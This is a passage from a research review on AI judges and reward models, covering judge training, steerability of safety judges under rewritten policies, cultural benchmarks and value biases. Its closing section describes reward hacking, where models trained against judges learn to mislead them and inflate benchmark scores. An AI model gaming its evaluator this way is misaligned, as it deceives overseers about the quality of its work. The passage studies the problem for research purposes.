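A lighter alternative to full retraining is to give an existing judge some extra training on newer answers. Singh and colleagues did this for the DPO judges on DeepScaleR. In their table of scores, full retraining was still about four points better on stronger models' answers for all three base models, which does not support their claim that the extra training removes most of that advantage for two of them. A judge's FutureProof score can improve because the judge gets worse on weaker models' answers. Mistral Small 24B's score rose from −3.2 to −0.8, mainly because its accuracy on weaker models' answers fell by 1.7 points, while its accuracy on stronger models' answers rose by only 0.7.

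Results with a different kind of judge were more encouraging. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge's stated probabilities on answers from four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, then froze the judge and used it on answers from another model that was still in training. The average gap between the judge's probabilities and how often the answers were right was 0.074, about half the 0.141 of a more conventional judge built on the same model. Good calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a judge that gives a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but wrong 40% of the time.

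### New questions

Singh and colleagues also compared judges on questions from their training data, with freshly written answers, and on questions they had never seen:

QuestionGen = Acc(unseen questions) − Acc(seen questions)

Scores were lower on new questions than on questions seen in training in 29 of the 30 reported cases. The largest gap was 10.2 points, for Mistral Small 24B trained on stronger models' answers by the combined method, which scored 81.3% on seen questions and 71.1% on new ones. The untrained model scored about the same on both (37.7% and 38.0%), so training caused the gap.

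This is probably because a judge trained on a mathematics problem retains some information about its answer, which it can use to check new attempts. If so, the gap comes more from an advantage on familiar questions than from a failure on new ones, where the judge still scored nearly twice as high as its base model. Developers who test a judge on questions from its training set will overestimate how well it does on new questions, even if all the attempted answers are new.

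The unseen questions came from the same two datasets, so the study does not test judges on unfamiliar kinds of questions, such as legal questions for a judge trained on mathematics, or questions about loyalty to a friend for a judge trained on law.

### Larger and reasoning judges

Most of these judges have 24 billion parameters or fewer, and none of Huang and colleagues' judges was trained to reason with reinforcement learning. *JudgePanel* includes larger judges and reasoning judges in its comparison. It also trained its own judge from Qwen3-14B on about 8,500 written panel discussions. In each discussion, several models evaluated a pair of replies separately, discussed their disagreements and reached a verdict. The researchers kept only the discussions whose verdict matched a human label. The trained judge writes the whole discussion by itself. The table shows accuracy in percent.

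| Judge | Kind | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted | 63.1 | 84.5 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | Prompted, reasoning | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 |
| Skywork-Critic, 70 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 65.8 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Think-J, 32 billion | Generative | 63.7 | 90.5 | 79.8 |
| JudgePanel, 14 billion | Generative | 74.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 |
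| JudgePanel with extra labelled examples | Generative | 77.9 | 93.3 | 90.0 |

Skywork-Critic and Think-J were slightly ahead of the prompted reasoning model on RewardBench but well behind it on RM-Bench. JudgePanel's judge was trained on discussions of ordinary chat conversations that did not overlap with the benchmarks, so its lead is good evidence that a trained judge can handle unfamiliar questions. The comparison leaves out closed frontier models and the untrained Qwen3-14B. In R3's tests, prompted Qwen3-14B scored 81.5% on RM-Bench, so training may account for only about six points of the JudgePanel judge's score on that benchmark.

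For the last row, the researchers gave the judge a short round of extra training on 200 to 500 labelled examples per benchmark, taken from related but separate datasets. This added two to three and a half points on the benchmarks in the table. A benefits office could do the same with its own cases, provided its staff could agree on the labels.

*FairJudge* (2026) also claims that training for judging carries over between benchmarks. Its judges, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, matched or beat earlier trained judges such as PandaLM and JudgeLM on three benchmarks. One of the benchmarks is PandaLM's own test, and matching judges from 2023 is a modest standard in 2026.

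### A test for value-laden judgments

Singh and colleagues' study does not compare trained judges with a frontier judge, because GPT-4o served only as the teacher. Its questions also all have correct answers, so we can only guess whether its results apply to questions of value. The gap between seen and unseen questions might be smaller for the benefit question, because a judge has no answer to memorise. Newer replies might cause more trouble. Suppose a judge learned to prefer replies that mention talking to the friend first. If newer models' replies all mention it, that clue no longer helps the judge choose between them, and the replies may now differ in ways it never learned to weigh.

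One experiment would settle the matter. Researchers would take a current open model, a judge trained from it, and a prompted frontier model, and have all three judge the same contested questions under opposing standards, as in the test suggested at the end of the previous section. The researchers would vary the format, the aspect, the source of the replies and the type of question one at a time. For each change, the effect of training would be

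D = [Acc_new(trained) − Acc_familiar(trained)] − [Acc_new(base) − Acc_familiar(base)]

Singh and colleagues' figures for newer models' answers give a D of −3.5 for Mistral Small 24B with the combined method and +3.1 for Ministral 8B with DPO. A clearly negative D on contested questions would mean that training makes judges narrower. A D near zero would justify training only if the trained judge also matched the frontier model on the unfamiliar items, because a judge can do as well after a shift as before and still be worse than the frontier model.

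## Does specialized training improve or narrow judgments about values?

A benefits office that has answered letters for twenty years has a standard of good advice that is not fully written down. In thousands of cases, its staff have balanced speaking plainly about the law against leaving the user free to decide. The strongest reason to train a judge on these cases is that they show how staff weighed the two considerations, which a prompt can only name. The judge can learn that weighing, including exceptions that staff would struggle to put into words. A prompted frontier model would not be neutral either, because it has its developer's priorities.

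Specialized training may narrow a judge's judgments about values because labels leave out information. For example, a label may record that staff preferred a reply explaining the user's options to one telling the user to report a friend, but not their reasons or who disagreed. If 60% of the staff would choose the first reply, the majority in a random panel of five chooses it about 68% of the time, and the majority in a panel of 101 does so about 98% of the time. A judge trained on majority verdicts therefore learns to be more certain than the staff are. If the office later changes its rules, the judge may keep giving verdicts that were right under the old ones.

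### Thirteen judges and a changed definition of safety

The two answers imply different behaviour when the written standard changes. Alloula and colleagues tested this on 13 judges. Ten were general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B. The other three had extra training for safety judgments: Meta's Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the smaller of the two OpenAI models that accept a written policy at run time. They tested the judges on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, 194 English prompts that mention slang or events from after July 2024, and 1,000 items from the public benchmark Sorry-Bench.

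For the first two sets, professional annotators had recorded which of five categories each prompt touched on, such as self-harm or misinformation, and how severely. The team could therefore change the definition of "unsafe" and work out the new labels without new annotation. The base definition counts only severe content as unsafe. Variant A counts any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Variant B counts any mention of any category as unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources.

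The team measured steerability as the share of verdicts that changed:

Steer = (items with a different verdict under the new definition) / (all items)

A perfect judge's score on this measure equals the share of items whose correct label changed, which was over 15% for the multilingual prompts. The judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average.

Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 prompts and a judge that labels all of them correctly under the old definition. The new definition changes the correct label on 150 of them, but the judge changes only 50 verdicts. If all 50 changes are right, the judge still gets 100 prompts wrong and is 90% accurate. If 20 of the 50 are on prompts whose label did not change, it misses 120 and adds 20 new mistakes, which makes it 86% accurate. A judge that ignored the new definition would get 150 wrong and be 85% accurate. An office that looked only at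 accuracy could easily believe that any of these judges was applying the new definition.

Removing the definition changed accuracy against the base labels by no more than about two percentage points, and accuracy was sometimes slightly higher without it. The judges already had a similar boundary of their own, probably because the large developers' safety rules have much in common.

To test whether the idea of safety itself was the obstacle, the team removed the word and asked the judges to sort prompts into "category 1" and "category 2", using the same five topics and rules. This more than doubled steerability on the multilingual prompts. In the example, the judge would now change more than 100 verdicts, leaving fewer than 50 errors if all the changes were right. The judges had evidently understood the altered definitions well enough to apply them better when the categories had neutral names.

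More changed verdicts did not always mean more correct ones, however. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on safe items and on unsafe items, against the new labels. Guessing gives 50%. (For Sorry-Bench, the variants changed which kinds of request count as harmful.)

| Items judged | Variant A, as safety | Variant A, as categories | Variant B, as safety | Variant B, as categories |
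|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, prompt alone | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Multilingual, prompt and reply | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| New slang and events, prompt alone | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| New slang and events, prompt and reply | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Sorry-Bench, prompt and reply | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

Neutral wording raised accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons, usually by less than four points. In one it lowered accuracy by 19 points, to no better than guessing. The comparisons are good evidence about why judges resist new definitions, but neutral wording may be too unreliable for everyday use.

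### The rule about ball sports

The team also tested a deliberately absurd definition of safety, which made any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe. Most judges applied it to short texts about sports and school subjects with over 95% accuracy. Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse, which is consistent with the claim that training a judge for one task leaves it unable to do a simple related one. The paper does not list gpt-oss-safeguard among the failures. Its developers trained it to read written policies, while the other two learned from examples labelled under particular lists of hazards.

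The judges then applied the same rule to the multilingual prompts, where the right answer is always "safe", even for a hateful request, because none of them mentions a ball sport. Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small general model from Cohere, got between 15% and 45% of the truly unsafe prompts wrong, and Nemotron also made many mistakes. The Claude models had no special training as safety judges, so rigidity is not limited to fine-tuned judges. Some developers may want this rigidity. A judge that won't call incitement safe under a rule about football is disobeying its instructions, but the same habit would protect it from a user who supplies a malicious definition.

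Steerability seems to be a fairly stable trait. Judges that adapted to variant A also tended to adapt to variant B, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability had no reliable relation to agreement with human labels, so a developer cannot use an accuracy ranking to choose a steerable judge.

A judge that ignores a new rule may still respond to new facts. For the prompts with recent slang, the team added a note explaining each unfamiliar term, which raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. The notes helped less when the slang used familiar words. "Learn Chinese", for example, is sports slang telling a poor player that he may end up in a Chinese league, and no judge changed its verdict after this was explained. Of all 13 judges, Nemotron changed its verdicts most often when given notes. Some of those notes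 were irrelevant, so not every change was warranted, but the result is evidence against the claim that safety training makes a judge ignore context in general.

The experiment probably understates what some of these judges can do. The prompt told them to answer without explaining, so a judge such as gpt-oss-safeguard could not write out the reasoning its developers trained it to produce. The team also tested only a few definitions.

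### Following the threshold, stumbling over the wording

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found a more favourable result on how well judges follow the written policy. They tested five judges, none specially trained for judging, which read the record of what an AI agent did and decided whether it broke a safety policy. Four were small, cheap general models, and the fifth was GPT-5.6 Sol.

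Each policy had a strict and a lenient version covering the same risks. The strict version might forbid "any violation", and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations". When the lenient version replaces the strict one, a judge that reads the policy should change some verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and none the other way. In a separate test, a language model reworded the policy without changing its meaning, by altering the syntax, substituting synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked that each rewrite kept the same scope, force and exceptions. They agreed on 97% of the rewrites at the first attempt, and the team sent the rest back for rewriting.

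A judge can also change its mind when nothing has changed, so the team ran identical prompts three times and subtracted the rate of disagreement between runs:

excess flips = flips after an equivalent rewrite − flips between identical runs

GPT-5.4 mini changed 7.9% of its verdicts after equivalent rewrites and 6.8% between identical runs, so its excess is 1.1 percentage points. The table gives all figures in percent.

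| Judge | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Excess flips, equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 6.3 |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies, all but one went from "unsafe" to "safe", so these judges do respond to what the policy requires. However, moving the exceptions to the top of the policy would also change 91 of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts per 1,000 records, beyond its usual noise. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe".

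In Weng and colleagues' data, Gemini 3 Flash changed more than four times as many verdicts when the threshold changed as it did under equivalent rewrites, and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed about 20 times as many. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no excess flips. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". A better reading is that the judges follow the policy with some noise, which varies by judge and by policy. GPT-5.4 mini had the smallest excess of the four small judges under one base policy and the largest under another.

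It is also unclear whether the judges changed their verdicts as often as they should have. The team drew 300 records from its main benchmark, and human annotators had labelled half of them differently under strict and lenient standards. If the 200 records in the threshold test had the same proportion, a judge that agreed with the annotators would have changed about half of its verdicts. By that standard, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed too few and DeepSeek-V3.2 too many.

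### Why a judge can obey one policy and resist another

Changing the definition barely affected the judges' verdicts in one study, but many judges changed their verdicts in the other. The studies used different models, but the kind of change in definition probably matters more. Going from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations" requires a judge to give borderline cases the benefit of the doubt. Variant B requires it to label a request for self-harm resources unsafe, which contradicts its safety training.

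Alloula and colleagues describe this as a belief that new evidence can revise. Suppose a judge starts out 98% sure that a request for self-harm resources is safe, which is odds of 49 to 1. If the policy's written definition is evidence that favors "unsafe" over "safe" by ten to one, the odds fall to 4.9 to 1, and the judge still says "safe" with about 83% confidence. Suppose instead that an agent deleted a file without asking, and the judge is only 45% sure that this was safe. A lenient policy that favors "safe" by ten to one raises that to about 89%, and the verdict changes. The judge gives the written policy the same weight in both cases, but its verdict changes only in the second, where it started out less certain.

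The records in the second study were also closer to the boundary, since its designers deliberately included many on which the strict and lenient labels differ. The two studies agree where they overlap, in that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least steerable judges in the first, Claude Haiku 4.5's judgments changed least in the second, and the judgments of OpenAI's models changed readily in both.

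The results on wording are also compatible. Alloula and colleagues found that rewording their instructions in three ways hardly changed accuracy, but individual verdicts can change while accuracy stays about the same. Weng and colleagues' judges changed several percent of their verdicts after rewording or on identical runs. Some of the 5% of verdicts that Alloula and colleagues' judges changed under new definitions may therefore reflect wording or noise rather than obedience to the definitions. The two figures come from different judges and tasks, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other.

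### Accuracy inside the specialty

An office whose rules never change might accept a rigid judge that was accurate on the one task it had learned. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to check that accuracy first. Its researchers collected replies from four open models to 100 harmful requests, some sent plainly and some with one of four techniques for getting around refusals. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

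All four judges in the main test were trained specifically to judge harm: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. On a balanced set of 2,746 replies, they did only slightly better than guessing, which gives 50%. The paper gives their average accuracy over all requests as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy varied with the model that wrote the replies. It scored as low as 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and up to 58% on replies by a larger Gemma model.

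A badly placed cut-off does not explain this. The researchers also measured how often a judge scores a harmful reply higher than a harmless one, which does not depend on any cut-off. On Llama 3.1 8B's replies, JailJudge's rate ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attack methods, where 0.5 is chance.

These figures come from hard cases, not ordinary use. People labelled only the replies that a fifth fine-tuned judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which the other judges would probably have recognised, and left many replies that had misled StrongREJECT and could well mislead judges with similar training. The labellers also counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even when its instructions would not work. This is one of several possible standards, and a judge that had learned to look for usable help would score lower for applying a different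 one.

The study found that specialized training did not make four judges reliable under attack, but it tested no prompted general model on these replies, so it cannot show that prompting would have worked better. General models also made many errors on the less adversarial prompts from Alloula and colleagues. All 13 judges averaged 67.2% balanced accuracy on the multilingual prompts under the base definition, where they scored highest.

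### Values that come with the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that a trained judge's values come partly from the language model it is built on, and not only from the labels its developer chooses. They studied ten leading scalar reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and others on Meta's Llama models.

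They asked each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, which ranks all possible one-token answers without sampling. Half of the 54 versions of the question asked for the worst thing instead. The team then looked up where the words on two lists from psychology fell in the ranking. One list covers agency, or the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, or ties to other people ("love", "family", "friendship"). The other sorts words by five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

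Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For answers about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as it should if the rankings express approval. The gap was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and both families favored communion words over agency words in their ten highest-scoring answers. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words there, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

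The results on moral concerns are harder to interpret. When asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For the worst thing, this pattern clearly reversed only for care. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both questions, so that gap may reflect how readily a model produces such words rather than what it values.

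To trace the source, the team compared the language models themselves. They scored each token by how much more likely one model was to give it than another, weighted by how likely either was to give it at all:

score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

In this score, p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the score is 0.3 × 1.61, or about 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of 0.000001 and 0.0001 has a larger ratio, but its score is only about 0.0002, so it does not distort the list. In the comparison of two small models, "Freedom" ranked first out of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size. The leaning therefore exists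 before anyone trains a reward model.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings. The gap between the two models' scores was widest at the start. Training narrowed it by raising Gemma's scores for words such as "choice" and Llama's for words such as "families", but the narrowing stopped about a third of the way through. With a larger dataset, it took around 100,000 preference pairs to reduce the gap substantially. A third family, Qwen, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma, and 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the others.

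The base models already had their own leanings on values, so training did not narrow models that began neutral. It also did not simply give them the raters' values, since two models trained on the same raters' judgments still differed. More data moved the models further from their starting points, which supports the view that training can teach a standard, but small datasets left much of the original leaning in place. Many of the trained judges described earlier, including R3, learned from far fewer than 100,000 examples. However, those judges generate text and were trained by other methods, so the 100,000 figure may not apply to them.

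The study provides little evidence about how such a leaning affects the judgment of a whole reply. Reply A suggests talking to the friend, which fits a preference for communion, but it also leaves the decision to the user, which fits a preference for agency. We can't tell from one-word answers which base model would favour it.

### Reward models on cultural norms

Cultural norms are a good place to test whether training can teach a community's standards. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 items from ten cultures that covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and language such as idioms. As in RewardBench 2, a judge picks the best of four replies. The value items start from questions in the World Values Survey, an international survey of public opinion. Strong models wrote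 the right replies using notes on the matching culture, and models given notes that did not match wrote other replies.

The best judge, a prompted Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, averaged 76.5% accuracy, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 75.9%. The best scalar reward model reached 73.0%. Judges did consistently well on safety and worst on values, where their accuracy also varied most between cultures.

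The team then trained its own generative reward models with GRPO on public preference data and data it had collected itself. In this method, called Think-as-Locals, the judge writes criteria suited to the culture before giving a verdict. Besides the usual reward for a correct verdict, the judge receives a second reward for writing helpful criteria, equal to the log probability of the correct verdict with the criteria minus the log probability without them. For example, criteria that raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.8 give a reward of ln 0.8 − ln 0.4, or about 0.69.

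The next table gives percent accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB and of M-RewardBench, a translated test of general judging.

| Judge | Training for judging | General test | Cultural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 77.1 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | Its original data | 77.8 | 54.6 |
| RM-R1, 7 billion | The team's data | 79.2 | 75.5 |
| Think-as-Locals, 7 billion | The team's data | 80.4 | 78.8 |
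| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 86.0 | 71.4 |
| Think-as-Locals, 32 billion | The team's data | 89.5 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion | Its original data | 79.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | None | 92.3 | 76.0 |

The first three rows are the most useful because RM-R1 appears to start from the same Qwen2.5 model. Zhang and colleagues describe its original training as mostly about mathematics and code. With that training, it improved slightly on the general test and lost eight points on the cultural one. The same method with different data gained almost 13 points over the untrained model. Training therefore narrowed or improved the judge depending on the data. On cultural items, the best small judge beat a prompted model with more than 30 times as many parameters.

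That last result may be inflated, because the team that wrote the benchmark also collected part of the training data. A judge could learn patterns in how the benchmark's items are made, such as wrong replies tending to describe some other culture, without learning much about any culture. The team did check for one kind of shortcut. The stronger judges' scores changed a good deal when the team altered the central cultural fact in a reply, but little when it removed the culture's name, translated the reply or rephrased it. Weaker judges showed the reverse pattern. The trained judge's scores depended more on the central fact than its base model's did.

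The benchmark treats a country's survey results as the right answer, so a resident who disagrees with the majority is counted as wrong. Three annotators checked a sample of 200 items per culture and agreed more than 80% of the time, but they were judging whether replies fitted the culture, not reporting their own values. *CRISP* (2026), which trains a reward model on what is proper in different cultures, has two annotators score 100 responses from 1 to 5. They are given the cultural norm with each response, so they too apply a standard that someone else has supplied.

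Labels from people who actually hold differing views are harder to collect. *PLURAL* (2026), a paper on a dataset for aligning models with values around the world, reports that the team recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan to compare two models' replies. The team could not do the same in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because the recruitment platform had too few participants there. It also chose the 36 prompts on which an automatic score separated the models most, which makes differences in values easier to see but makes the results weak evidence of how people judge ordinary replies. The study tests models' replies, not judges, but a judge for contested questions would need labels from groups like these.

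### The missing comparison

Each of these studies holds fixed something that would have to vary to settle the dispute. Christian and colleagues kept the training the same and changed the base model. Zhang and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of apparently the same model, but used only one idea of a right answer. Weng and colleagues changed the written policy but used only untrained judges. Alloula and colleagues came closest, because their 13 judges include both gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a version of it with further training. Their discussion does not compare the two, though, and two models would be a small sample anyway.

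What is missing is the test proposed at the end of the previous section, which would give a base model and a judge trained from it the same value-laden items under criteria that the training did not contain. Its result would need two numbers, because a judge can change too little or change in the wrong places:

followed = (verdicts that changed correctly) / (items whose right label changed)

disturbed = (verdicts that changed) / (items whose right label stayed the same)

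In the 1,000-prompt example with 150 changed labels, suppose the untrained model adopts 75 of the new labels (50%) and changes its judgment on 34 of the other 850 prompts (4%), while the trained judge adopts 45 (30%) and changes its judgment on 8 (about 1%). Specialized training would then have made the judge more stable but less responsive to new labels. If both had been right on every prompt before the change, the untrained model would now make 109 errors and the trained judge 113. Their accuracy would be nearly equal, but the untrained model would better suit an office that rewrites its rules every year, and the trained judge one that never does.

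The test would also need a reworded version of each policy that keeps its meaning, as in Weng and colleagues' design, to show how many changes come from wording alone. The two gpt-oss models would be an easy place to start, since anyone can download them, and Alloula and colleagues have published their English prompts and testing software.

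## What happens when a model is trained against each kind of judge

On a fixed test, a judge scores existing replies. When a model is trained against a judge, the model writes the replies, and each update makes it more likely to write whatever the judge scored highly. A flaw in the judge that hardly affects its test results can therefore have a large effect on training.

Suppose a judge scores advice on the benefit question correctly from 0 to 9, except that it gives a 9 to any reply ending with a long list of helplines. If one test reply in 1,000 has such a list and deserves a 4, the judge's mean squared error is 25/1,000, or 0.025, which looks almost perfect. But a training run samples many thousands of replies, so the list will soon turn up. Say that seven replies in a group of eight deserve a 6 and get it, while the eighth has the list, deserves a 4 and gets a 9. The mean is 6.375 and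 the standard deviation 0.99, so GRPO gives the worst reply an advantage of 2.65 and each of the better ones −0.38. Helpline lists will become more common until most replies have one. This is reward hacking, or getting high scores from a judge without the quality the scores are meant to measure. The fine-tuned judges that preferred polished wrong answers on LLMBar would be easy to exploit in this way.

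### Why accuracy is a weak guide

Some of a judge's errors do no harm in training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model mathematically and found that a wrong score hardly matters if the model being trained almost never writes that reply. A wrong score also usually doesn't matter if it is below the trained model's current average score, because training makes such replies rarer anyway.

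Some scoring errors even help training. In one simulation, the best output scores 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the model starts out more likely to produce the mediocre output than the best one. With these correct scores, training puts most of the probability on the mediocre output and stalls there. If the mediocre output wrongly gets −1, training moves straight to the best one. By the same logic, training against a judge that is too harsh on bland but acceptable advice could produce a better adviser than training against an accurate judge.

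Shang and colleagues then trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, using another reward model to stand in for true quality. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Adjusting the accuracy measure to ignore errors that should be harmless usually raised the correlation, but not above 0.4.

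Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it picks replies much better than it predicts the results of training against it. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies, and the quality of the chosen replies had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model against 17 reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method. The model started at 54.1 on a set of general tests, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimization (DPO) had achieved.

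Some high-scoring reward models did much worse when used to train another model, because they came from a different base model than the one being trained or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to repeat a top reward model's recipe on their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Small judges tuned to imitate a large one

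Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale ran the most detailed study of training against judges. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 replies from 0 to 9. They then tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges also learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning, and then had a round of GRPO, which mainly corrected badly formatted output.

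Each judge then supplied the rewards for GRPO training of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B on prompts that the judges had not seen. The reference scored the trained models on 1,000 further prompts. If a judge's scores go up while the reference's go down, the trained model is reward hacking by exploiting errors in the judge's imitation of the reference.

The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference on 738 test examples (Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100) and what happened when a model was trained against that judge.

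| Judge | Agreement | Result of training against it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, untuned | 41.73 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, tuned | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, tuned with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B, distilled reasoning and GRPO | 85.94 | Reference's scores kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled reasoning and GRPO | 89.34 | Reference's scores kept rising |
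| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |

Tuning more than doubled the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement, yet every model trained against a non-reasoning judge learned to hack it. Most of these models eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge while the reference's scores for them fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak in the reference's scores and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also penalised the trained model for drifting from its original probabilities, but none of the four penalty strengths they tried stopped the hacking.

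A judge's agreement with the reference did not predict how well it worked in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table but still failed. The 4-billion-parameter judge with distilled reasoning had lower agreement than either tuned 14-billion judge, but the reference's scores kept rising when models were trained against it. Distillation raised the 4-billion judge's agreement by less than one point, but without it the trained models went back to hacking.

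The reference judge wrote a separate rubric for each prompt. These rubrics raised the untuned 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 and the tuned judge's by about two points, but they did not make up for the missing reasoning. Training the reasoning with reinforcement learning alone was not enough either, perhaps because a judge trained this way can reach the right score by reasoning differently from the reference judge, with weaknesses of its own.

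Liu and colleagues also distilled 8-billion-parameter judges from shorter reasoning. The low-effort judge wrote 43 tokens on average and reached an agreement of 79.88, the medium-effort judge wrote 200 and reached 85.99, and the high-effort judge wrote 982 and reached 89.34. Models trained against the low-effort judge hacked it more severely than those trained against the medium-effort judge, and on average neither judge did as well as the high-effort one. Judge size also mattered, as models trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge eventually got worse. They still peaked higher and fell less than models trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

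### Where the rising scores came from

The team inspected about 100 outputs from a Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter distilled reasoning judge. The model consistently misled the judges, and its gains came from this rather than from better answers. The reference judge's scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, which fits a model that had found a way to exploit the judges. The judges' prompt already told them to give very low scores to replies written to win a high score, and several rewrites of the prompt did not help the reference judge detect the problem.

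The same model also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which a prompted GPT-4.1 compares a model's replies with a baseline model's. The table gives the benchmark's style-corrected scores, in percent, for this model and for a second Llama model, which the team trained against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compares pairs of replies.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
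|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against the pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against the pointwise judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

At face value, these scores would put a small model from 2024 almost level with o3. The second Llama model's gains also came from misleading the judge. Training against the pairwise judge took about six times as long. The two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark than the Llama model, so the result also depends on the starting model.

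A likely explanation is that training exploits whichever errors are easiest to find. A non-reasoning judge makes many errors that the reference judge does not, so the reference can expose them. A judge that closely imitates the reference's reasoning makes fewer errors of its own, so training goes on long enough to find errors that the two judges share. Better imitation then makes the failure harder to detect because the reference's scores rise along with the judge's, and in this study only human readers noticed it.

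The success with GPT-4.1 shows that the problem isn't limited to one judge, but it may not extend much further. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so they may share more weaknesses than models from different companies. Arena-Hard can also use Gemini 2.5 as its judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are more clearly labelled. Scoring the same outputs with Gemini 2.5 would be a cheap way to test whether the problem extends to another company's model.

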